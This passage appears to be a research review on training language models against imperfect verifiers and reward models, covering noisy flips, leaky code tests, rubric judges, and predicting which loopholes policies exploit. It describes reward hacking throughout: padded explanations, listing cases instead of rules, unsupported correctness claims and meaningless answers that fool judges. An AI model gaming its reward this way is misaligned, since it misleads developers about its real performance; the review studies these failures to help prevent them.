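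If the verifier accepts wrong responses at rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b$, the factor becomes $1-a-b$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that when this factor is positive and training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model, the verifier's errors change the speed of training but not its end point.

Hou (2026) argues in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that GRPO cancels the factor of 0.8 exactly, because multiplying every reward in a group by 0.8 leaves the advantages unchanged. But flips change individual rewards from one to zero or zero to one instead of scaling the whole group, and GRPO normalizes the rewards after those changes. In a group of eight responses with four correct, a 10% flip rate leaves the correct ones with about 82% of their original advantage on average. If only one response is correct, its average advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.86,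 or 70% of the original.

Flips also create spurious updates. A group of eight wrong responses normally produces no update, but with 10% flips, 57% of such groups contain at least one accepted response. The resulting updates reinforce arbitrary mistakes, so they add noise to training without consistently favoring any one mistake.

### When the policy can repeat the error

The derivation fails if the verifier favors a pattern that the policy can reproduce. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses at random and accepts 10% of wrong ones, so $1-a-b$ is still 0.8, but the wrong responses it accepts are exactly those that claim to have double-checked the answer.

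| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with the claim | 1 |
| Wrong, without the claim | 0 |

A wrong response with the claim now gets a higher reward than a correct one. As training removes the other wrong responses, the verifier's false-positive rate climbs from 10% toward 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy stalled or collapsed in experiments with repeatable errors of this kind.

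Hou compares the two kinds of error directly by training a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems for 80 steps, separately with each of three rewards. One reward was exact, one flipped 10% of the exact reward's verdicts, and one checked only whether the response had the required format. Each imperfect reward had two runs.

| Reward | Test accuracy | Share of the exact reward's gain |
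|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | – |
| Exact | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% flipped | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| Format only | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

With the format reward, the policy produced the right format 97% of the time, so solving problems could earn it almost no additional reward. The exact reward had only one run, so the percentages in the last column are rough, but the difference between flips and format is much larger than the spread between runs.

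Hou computed each flip in this experiment from the text of the response, so identical responses always got the same verdict, but changing one word could change the verdict. An error can therefore be repeatable and still do little harm, provided that similar responses don't share it.

Flips also hurt training less than they hurt selection. When Hou used the verifier with 10% flips to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model, the gain was only 57% of that from a perfect verifier. Selection relies on one top-scoring answer, while training combines many groups of answers.

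### Noisy tests for code

The 20% noise tolerance mentioned at the start comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they chose groups of 16 responses at random and reversed every test result in those groups. They scored the model on 90 other problems using the true test results, averaging two evaluations from late in training.

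| Groups reversed | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | – |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The losses are small up to 30%, although the intervals include a loss of nearly three points at 20%. Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It exactly reverses the group's update, so with 10% of groups reversed, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual responses at the same 10% rate, the policy's best score was 86.4, compared with 90.0 without noise. Reversing individual test results gave 85.4.

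The noise also did not affect a penalty for responses without a code block. The model scored only 48.7 before training, partly because many responses ran out of space before finishing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish and format an answer.

They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a four-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. This is the usual sign that a policy is exploiting its judge, although they did only one run with each judge.

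### Cheap judges for open-ended answers

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. They screened 52 models, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as the reference.

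Averaged over the three subjects, policies trained with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each setting, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the reference models. On the medical questions, it cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't show that the cheap judge matches the expensive ones as a reward, because no policy was trained on the reference models' grades. Gemma 4 26B was also selected after its policies' results were known.

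Agreement with the reference models only partly predicted which judges worked. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter policy on the hard medical questions. A judge's F1 score is 1 if it and the reference models mark exactly the same criteria as met.

| Judge | F1 score | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
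| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Two judges with the same F1 score produced the best and worst policies in the table. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the failure with the judge Qwen3 8B, which was grading a copy of itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller policies also ended below their starting scores with this judge. A developer who chose a judge by F1 score alone could have picked one that made the policy worse.

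The study did not test for exploitation, although one result suggests it should have. On the legal and financial questions, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. The longer answers may have been better, or the judges may have rewarded length. If the reference models also reward length, the measured scores would be too high.

### Results that disagree

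Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They use this to reconcile the results showing that training tolerates verifier errors with the results of Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that a model can learn from entirely wrong answer keys. The keys were supposedly wrong answers written by a language model, but at least 16% of them were correct. They removed the correct ones and trained a mathematics model on the rest. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

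These errors are harder to average out than flips, because each wrong key rewards the same answer every time, and the policy already tends to make that mistake. The policy earned more than twice as much reward on the wrong keys as on the correct ones. Even so, Zhu and Kang found an average loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong. Their result refutes the claim that answer keys hardly matter, but it is consistent with tolerating a small share of wrong ones.

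Natural errors can do more harm. Training on 600 database questions, 62% of which contained mistakes, gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training on corrected versions of the same questions.

### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Most of these experiments added errors artificially. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in the MBPP tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data.

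Each problem has about three original tests, which some wrong programs pass. Another project, MBPP+, provides about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained one set of policies with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests alone. Everything else was the same: a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, 250 training problems, 400 steps of GRPO and five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of policies on 292 held-out problems.

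Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem from the model. A problem's leakiness was how often programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

The policies trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead on the held-out problems. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. The extra tests supplied both the reward and the final scores, which should if anything favor the policies trained on them, so the small difference is good evidence that the leaks did little damage to average performance.

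But training raised held-out scores by only about two points in either case. A loss of 1.5 points would have counted as acceptable even though it would have erased most of that gain, and the upper bound of 0.75 points still allows for losing more than a third of it.

About 15% of the responses that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share stayed flat throughout training. These failures were concentrated on the problems that the check before training had flagged. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its share of rewarded responses that failed the extra tests was 0.80.

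Zhang then examined all 2,821 of these responses, because the extra tests can be wrong too. Some tests rejected correct programs, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, or ran out of time. After excluding such cases, 47.6% of the responses were wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. This part of the analysis was not preregistered, and the figure was 69% until Zhang found more faults in the tests. The figures for two other small models were 45% and 63%.

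### How the average can hold while wrong work earns reward

The untrained models already wrote the kinds of wrong programs that later earned reward, and training did not make these programs more common among accepted responses. On most problems, nearly all the accepted programs were correct, so training still taught the policy to write working code. But in 11.9% of the groups with an accepted response, every accepted response failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to incorrect programs.

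The policy also had little chance to learn the leaks. The published counts imply about 6,400 responses per run, or roughly three groups for each training problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually no use on another, so the policy would have had to learn most leaks separately in those few attempts. If a judge instead overrates a certain phrase, the policy can practice using that phrase on every prompt.

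An average can also hide a large drop on a few problems. The check before training found measurable leaks in only 47 of the 292 held-out problems, so the policies trained on the original tests could have lost nine points on those 47 while the overall average fell by only about 1.5. In an analysis that was not preregistered, they were 1.6 points behind on the 47 and level on the other MBPP problems. However, the difference on the leaky problems was reversed for one of the two other models, so it may not be real.

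To judge a mitigation, developers need to count the wrong responses that earn reward as well as measure the policy's accuracy. One mitigation, replacing the original tests with the extra ones, barely improved held-out accuracy, but it stopped hundreds of wrong programs from earning reward and removed most of an 8.4-point inflation in the training reward. Accuracy alone could easily understate the value of a prompt gate too.

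The results also favor screening out only the worst problems over screening out every problem with a leak. Of the 250 training problems, 77 had measurable leaks, but Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for the worst 18 would remove about half of the rewarded responses that failed the extra tests. Developers could instead drop those 18 problems, which are 7% of the total, although for some of them the extra tests are what is wrong.

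### Where errors are tolerable

Whether a restriction can help depends most on the type of error. Purely random errors are equally common on every prompt and response, so restricting training to some of them would not make the rewards more reliable. Developers can sample more responses or train for longer instead. When errors belong to particular prompts, as with leaky tests, developers can weigh what they would lose by dropping those prompts against the harm the prompts do. If the policy can repeat an error across many prompts, a low error rate at the start of training gives little assurance about the rate later.

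How much noise is safe also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still trained Qwen2.5-7B to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. A larger policy might learn more from the correct verdicts but might also find exploits that a small one cannot.

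A short run can make imperfect rewards look either worse or better than they are. When errors are random, the run may end before the policy has caught up, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model can keep it from ever catching up. A short run may also end before the damage from exploitable errors appears. The policy trained with the four-billion-parameter judge reached its best score by step 39, and a developer who stopped there would have seen only improvement. Zhang also ran the two other models for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which only failing programs were rewarded did not grow. For one of those models, though, the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points more than half the time.

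Whether an imperfect reward is good enough also depends on what the developer counts as harm. If the aim is a higher average score on short programming problems, the original MBPP tests were good enough for the models Zhang trained. If people will run the policy's programs without checking them, the developer also needs to know which wrong programs the tests accept, and the average score doesn't show this.

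## Whether exploitation happens outside the covered region or inside it

The wrong programs that passed the original MBPP tests were ordinary short Python functions, and the untrained models already wrote them. Denying reward to unfamiliar responses would have removed few of these programs. A restriction can only prevent failures outside the region it allows, so its value for a task depends on how much of the exploitation happens outside that region.

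Developers approximate the covered region with a coverage test, such as a minimum probability for each token or a required format. In this section, a response is inside the region if it passes this test, even if its reward is wrong.

### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

Suppose doctors judge whether answers to medical questions name the right treatment, and a developer trains a reward model on their judgments.

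The reward model makes an extrapolation error when it gives a high score to a policy output unlike any answer the doctors judged, such as a string of invented abbreviations. Neither the training data nor the test data give any reason to trust that score.

An amplified error starts as a rare mistake by the reward model on familiar answers. For example, the reward model might accept answers that recommend the right drug at ten times the right dose. If these make up 1% of the test answers and the reward model is right about the rest, the developer will measure 99% accuracy. Training can then make the overdoses common.

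An omission occurs when the reward doesn't measure something that matters. The doctors marked only whether the right treatment appears, so an answer that lists it among five useless ones is correct by their standard. The reward model can match the doctors' marks every time while the policy learns to list every treatment it can.

A coverage test can catch extrapolation errors, but it will usually let amplified errors through, because the responses containing them resemble ones in the test data. Omissions can affect even the most familiar responses. More labels of the same kind could correct the overdose mistake, but stopping the lists would require the doctors to judge something new.

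### How far a small tested error can grow

For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the reward's test data, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the trained policy, and $e(y)$ the size of the reward's error on it. The tested error is the average $\varepsilon = \sum_y p(y)\,e(y)$. If the policy is at most $C$ times as likely as the test data to produce any response, then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; \sum_y C\,p(y)\,e(y) \;=\; C\varepsilon$$

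With rewards from 0 to 1, a tested error of 0.02 and $C = 5$, the average error on the policy's responses is at most 0.1. With $C = 50$, the bound is 1.0, which guarantees nothing because no error can be larger than that.

Even mild selection can produce such values of $C$. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ samples makes a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was before. Suppose 2% of responses are worthless but get the top score from the reward model, which scores all the others correctly. The highest-scoring of five samples is then worthless 9.6% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 is worthless 64% of the time.

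The average tested error also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A reward that is off by 0.02 on every response has the same average error as one that is off by a full point on 2% of responses, but the first error stays at 0.02 whatever the policy writes, while the second can rise to 1. The bound from Tang and colleagues given earlier distinguishes these cases because it uses the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight. When no response becomes more than 50 times as likely, their bound is at most 0.14 for the first reward and 1.0 for the second.

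Keeping the policy inside the support of the data makes $C$ finite, but $C$ can still be very large. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization allows any token with an estimated probability above 0.0001. A policy that always chose a token just above this threshold would make that token nearly 10,000 times as likely as it is in the data, and these factors multiply across tokens.

Developers could limit $C$ directly, but this would also limit learning. With $C = 5$, an answer that makes up 1% of the test data could never exceed 5% of the policy's answers, even if it were the best one.

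### From reward error to regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available alternative. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat J$ its average measured reward. Suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest measured reward, while $\pi^*$ has the highest true reward. The regret splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

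The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest measured reward. The other two are reward errors, so the regret is at most $(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon$, where each $C$ is the largest ratio for that policy.

When a task has only a few possible answers, a low tested error can therefore guarantee low regret. If there are ten answers and each makes up 10% of the test data, neither ratio can exceed 10, and a tested error of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.02. An essay prompt has too many possible responses for this to help. However small the tested error is, all of it may come from a few worthless responses to which the reward model gives its top score. The policy with the highest measured reward would write only those responses, and its regret would be close to the maximum.

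*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives regret bounds for greedy and pessimistic policies that distinguish how well the data cover one policy from how well they cover all policies. It constructs cases in which the data cover the best policy far better than the full set of policies. Pessimistic training aims to benefit from this difference by avoiding poorly covered policies. Pessimistic training can't help when the test labels omit something, because the error measured with those labels doesn't include the omission.

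### Padding that an audit had already tested

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives the clearest case of exploitation on familiar responses. Its four-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The exact verifier computed which features had determined the decision, then rewarded explanations for citing those features and penalized them for citing irrelevant ones.

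One of the degraded verifiers, the sufficiency verifier, checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited all ten always passed. A recall-only verifier checked whether the explanation included the relevant features but ignored any extra ones. An outcome-only verifier checked only the decision.

Before training, the researchers audited each verifier on explanations built to be faithful, incomplete, padded with extra features or wrong. They measured the selection error, which is how often a verifier picks the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained a policy against each verifier for 150 steps. The starting policy's true score was 0.731. Where a table cell has two values, they come from separate runs.

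| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Final true score | Features cited, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Random noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Some features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |

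In its first run, the sufficiency verifier gave the final policy an average score of 0.940 on new requests, while the true score was 0.667. Over both runs, training against the verifier led to a true score 0.218 points lower than training on the exact reward did. About 0.08 of this gap was a decline from the starting score, and the other 0.14 was improvement that only training on the exact reward produced.

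The audit had included padded explanations, and early in training the policy already cited five or six features on average, so a coverage test based on either source would probably have admitted an explanation with eight. The sufficiency verifier also applied its criterion correctly. The failure was that the criterion omitted precision.

Some of the harm in the table is not exploitation. The outcome-only verifier had the worst selection error, but it soon gave every response in most groups the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Random noise lowered the true score about as much as the sufficiency verifier did, without a comparable increase in cited features.

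The size of the loss is uncertain. In ten further comparisons using a second implementation, the loss from the sufficiency verifier ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points. It was more than two standard errors above zero in seven of them.

### Rubrics that miss faults

The sufficiency verifier was a program with a deliberate flaw. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied more natural failures, with language models as judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a judge marked which criteria on a rubric the answer met. GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three more capable models applied the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

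During training, they looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Subject | Wrongly marked as met before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
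| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two percentage columns have different denominators. The error rate before training covers every criterion, while the exploitation rate covers only new credits, where mistakes are likely to be more common. The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements. But with GPT-4o-mini, the judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain by step 450.

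These look mostly like amplified errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loosely related claim. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other.

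This doesn't prove the answers stayed inside the region where the judges had been tested. The categories are broad enough to fit many new exploits, and a language model did the categorizing. The tests before training used the starting policy's answers, but medical answers became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B. A coverage test that included length might have rejected many of the longer answers.

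The rubrics also had an omission that a better judge couldn't fix. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

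One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A policy can earn more reward by adding facts and disclaimers, and it loses little if some of them are wrong or irrelevant.

The comparison without rubrics probably exaggerates the decline. The panel had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual correctness scale also counted false claims, so a longer answer would score worse than a short one with the same error rate. Even so, the panel members agreed on the direction of the changes, and overall quality declined less with the stronger judge. Restricting training to criteria that the judge marks accurately would not solve this problem, because the judge can be right about every criterion while the answer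 gets worse.

### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

An omission can also make a task trivial, as in the earlier example of models that listed labels instead of inferring a rule (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*). The researchers gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car, but some models just listed the eastbound trains by name.

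To detect this, Helff and colleagues checked each answer again after renaming the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still passes the new check, but a list of names doesn't. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the new one. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-nano gave 368 shortcut answers and GPT-5 gave four. The eight models with no known or presumed reinforcement learning with such verifiers gave none. The difference could have other causes, since the models differ in many ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5.

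Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in whether the original check or the renaming check supplied the reward, and did one run with each. In the run with the original check, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the original reward kept rising while the reward after renaming leveled off, and the difference reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. In the run with the renaming check, the difference stayed near zero.

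Whether the lists were inside or outside the covered region depends on the coverage test. They seem to have been rare at first, so a test based on the starting policy's usual answers might have rejected them. A token-level test might have admitted them, because the prompt contains the same labels in the same notation. A format requirement that answers state a general rule would have stopped the plain lists, but GPT-5 wrote one answer as a rule that said a train goes east if it contains any of a long list of named cars. Renaming the objects before checking solved the problem more directly than any restriction on form, because it made the verifier measure what the task was about.

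### The evidence for extrapolation

These studies can't show how common failures inside the covered region are in general, because the rule-induction verifiers and most of the degraded verifiers were programs. A program has no training data to extrapolate from, so its failures will tend to be omissions or mistakes in the code. Learned reward models can also fail by extrapolating badly from their training data, and there is substantial evidence that they do.

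Dai and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy fell from about 76% on supported responses to 58% on unsupported ones, which is the most direct evidence that exploitation happens outside the covered region. But if the two kinds of response were equally common, more than a third of the reward model's wrong rankings would still be on supported ones.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above answers from GPT-5, although random text scored very low. High benchmark accuracy is therefore little assurance that a reward model will score text correctly when it is far from ordinary language. But they deliberately searched outside ordinary language and used no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the result doesn't show how often normal training reaches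 such text.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* comes closest to measuring where exploitation happens. The researchers trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. They had GPT-4 label the trained policy's responses as exploiting if they were overly cautious, off target, wordy or repetitive. In the reward model's internal representation, the exploiting responses were far from the starting policy's responses, while the others stayed close. The pattern held for four language models across 15 datasets.

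However, in an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploitation. Distance from the starting policy is also an imperfect substitute for distance from the reward model's training data here, because the starting policy was trained on chatbot conversations and the reward model on a separate set of preference comparisons.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that, among high-scoring responses, exploiting and good ones overlapped heavily in score but separated clearly along one direction in the reward model's internal representation. This separation is useful for detecting exploitation, but it doesn't show that the exploiting responses are outside the covered region. The boundary between flattering and honest answers, for example, could run through the middle of the training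 data, which may contain plenty of both.

Extrapolation is therefore a real problem for learned reward models, and a good reason to restrict which responses they score. The case for restriction is much weaker when a program or a rubric supplies the reward, because the known failures there come largely from what the reward doesn't check. Improving the criteria would help more in those cases than narrowing the set of responses.

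### How to settle the question for a particular task

Developers can measure where exploitation happens by labeling responses that exploit the reward model and checking whether the coverage test would have admitted them. They should choose the coverage test before training, then do a trial run without enforcing it, because enforcing it would suppress the failures they want to count. They save high-reward responses from several points in the trial run.

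The labels have to come from outside the training signal, since Moya and colleagues proved that developers can't tell from the training record which accepted responses are wrong. For known loopholes, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as exploiting if it earns the reward but fails once the loophole is removed. For example, if a policy may be copying a hint from the prompt, developers can replace the hint with a wrong one and see whether the policy still gets the right answer. For unknown loopholes, they need people or a stronger verifier to label the responses.

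Suppose they label 1,000 high-reward responses and get these results.

| | Coverage test rejects | Coverage test admits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | 150 | 50 |
| Good | 80 | 720 |

The restriction would remove 75% of the exploiting responses and 10% of the good ones, reducing exploitation from 20% of the sample to 6.5% of what remains. If the test rejected only 50 of the 200 exploiting responses and still removed 10% of the good ones, exploitation would be 17% of what remains. The row of good responses is needed because a test that rejected everything would also place all exploitation outside the region.

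These percentages describe the sample, not the result of a new run. Training could still amplify the 50 exploiting responses that the test lets through. Developers should also count distinct exploits, because one exploit repeated 150 times could make the coverage test look more effective than it is.

A careful judge should also apply the reward's own criteria to the responses that the test admits, as the panel did in the rubric study. If the judge rejects a response, the reward was wrong by those criteria, and more labels or a better verifier could fix the error. If the judge accepts a response that fails the task, the criteria omit something, and the developers need to change what they reward.

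## Whether exploitation can be predicted before training

A trial run shows where exploitation happens, but only after a policy has learned to exploit the reward, and with a large model the trial may take as much compute as the real run. Developers who want to set a restriction before training need a way to predict, with less compute, which of the verifier's mistakes the policy will exploit.

### Verifiers that test well and fail in training

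Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a verifier's accuracy on a test set can mislead as a predictor of exploitation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a two-part verifier. A program compared each answer with the known one, and when it rejected an answer, a small language model checked it again, because the program rejected some correct answers in unexpected notation, such as 45° instead of π/4.

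For the second opinion, they tried an off-the-shelf model and then a version of it they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. The table shows how each model did on answers the program had rejected, and the best result of the policy trained with that model.

| | Off-the-shelf | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct | 68% | 73% |
| Correct answers that it accepted | 49% | 62% |
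| Policy's average on six mathematics tests | 57.3% | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on both measures, yet training with it produced a worse policy, which scored barely above the 55.0% from training with the program alone. For about 450 iterations, the verifier's rewards agreed with a reference check by GPT-4o. Then the reward rose sharply and the reference score fell, because the policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematics in them. The same happened after about 400 steps on another mathematics dataset and about 200 steps on general science questions.

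Huang and colleagues also tested both verifiers directly on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers, but the results would not have predicted what happened in training either. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted one kind 20.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the fine-tuned verifier. Yet in training, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier with this kind of answer and one other, while no policy exploited the off-the-shelf verifier.

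A verifier's accuracy gives some indication of how much a policy will exploit it. In the rubric study described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues chose a strong judge that agreed with the reference panel on 92% of verdicts and a weak one that agreed on 76–82%, and the policy exploited the weak one much more. But a verifier can grade nearly all of the starting policy's responses correctly and still accept nonsense that the policy rarely writes at first.

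### Exposure

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes it and the verifier sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two frequencies to get a pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

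In one run with 256 responses per step, the two main patterns were claims that the answer was correct, with no working to support them.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

At the start of training, A earns reward more than twice as often as B, although a developer who tested only the judge would fix B first. Before the run, Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit A first, at around step 82 and most likely between steps 44 and 153. The policy began to exploit A at step 60 and never exploited B.

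### Testing the forecast

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues tracked. Even if a judge accepted every such answer, the policy would earn a reward from one about once every 36 steps.

They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version of the policy, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in a third. This made how often the policy wrote a pattern independent of how often the judges accepted it, which might not be true in ordinary training. The disadvantage is that exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

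The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps, each with one of seven judges as the only reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Three were control runs with nothing planted. The reference check was a program that compared answers with the known ones. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's answers that showed a pattern and were wrong but that the judge still approved. They dated exploitation from the first of two consecutive measurements at least five percentage points above the starting level.

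The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the runs.

| Forecast based on | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| The policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became much more frequent during training.

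These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure ranked the two patterns differently from either the false-positive rate or the frequency. The run with patterns A and B was one of these. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. Exploitation also began within the predicted range each time, though always earlier than the central estimate.

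The false-positive rate was still useful for predicting which patterns would be exploited. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The judge's overall accuracy did so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer who can test only the judge will get a good list of patterns likely to be exploited, but often in the wrong order.

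Exposure also helps explain the results of Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two verifiers on one fixed string for each pattern. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two of these strings on 63% and 61% of problems, while the off-the-shelf verifier accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, all three versions of the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier. Only one version exploited the off-the-shelf verifier, and it was the only version for which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. Averages over many variants of a pattern can hide such differences, so an audit needs to include the exact strings the policy writes.

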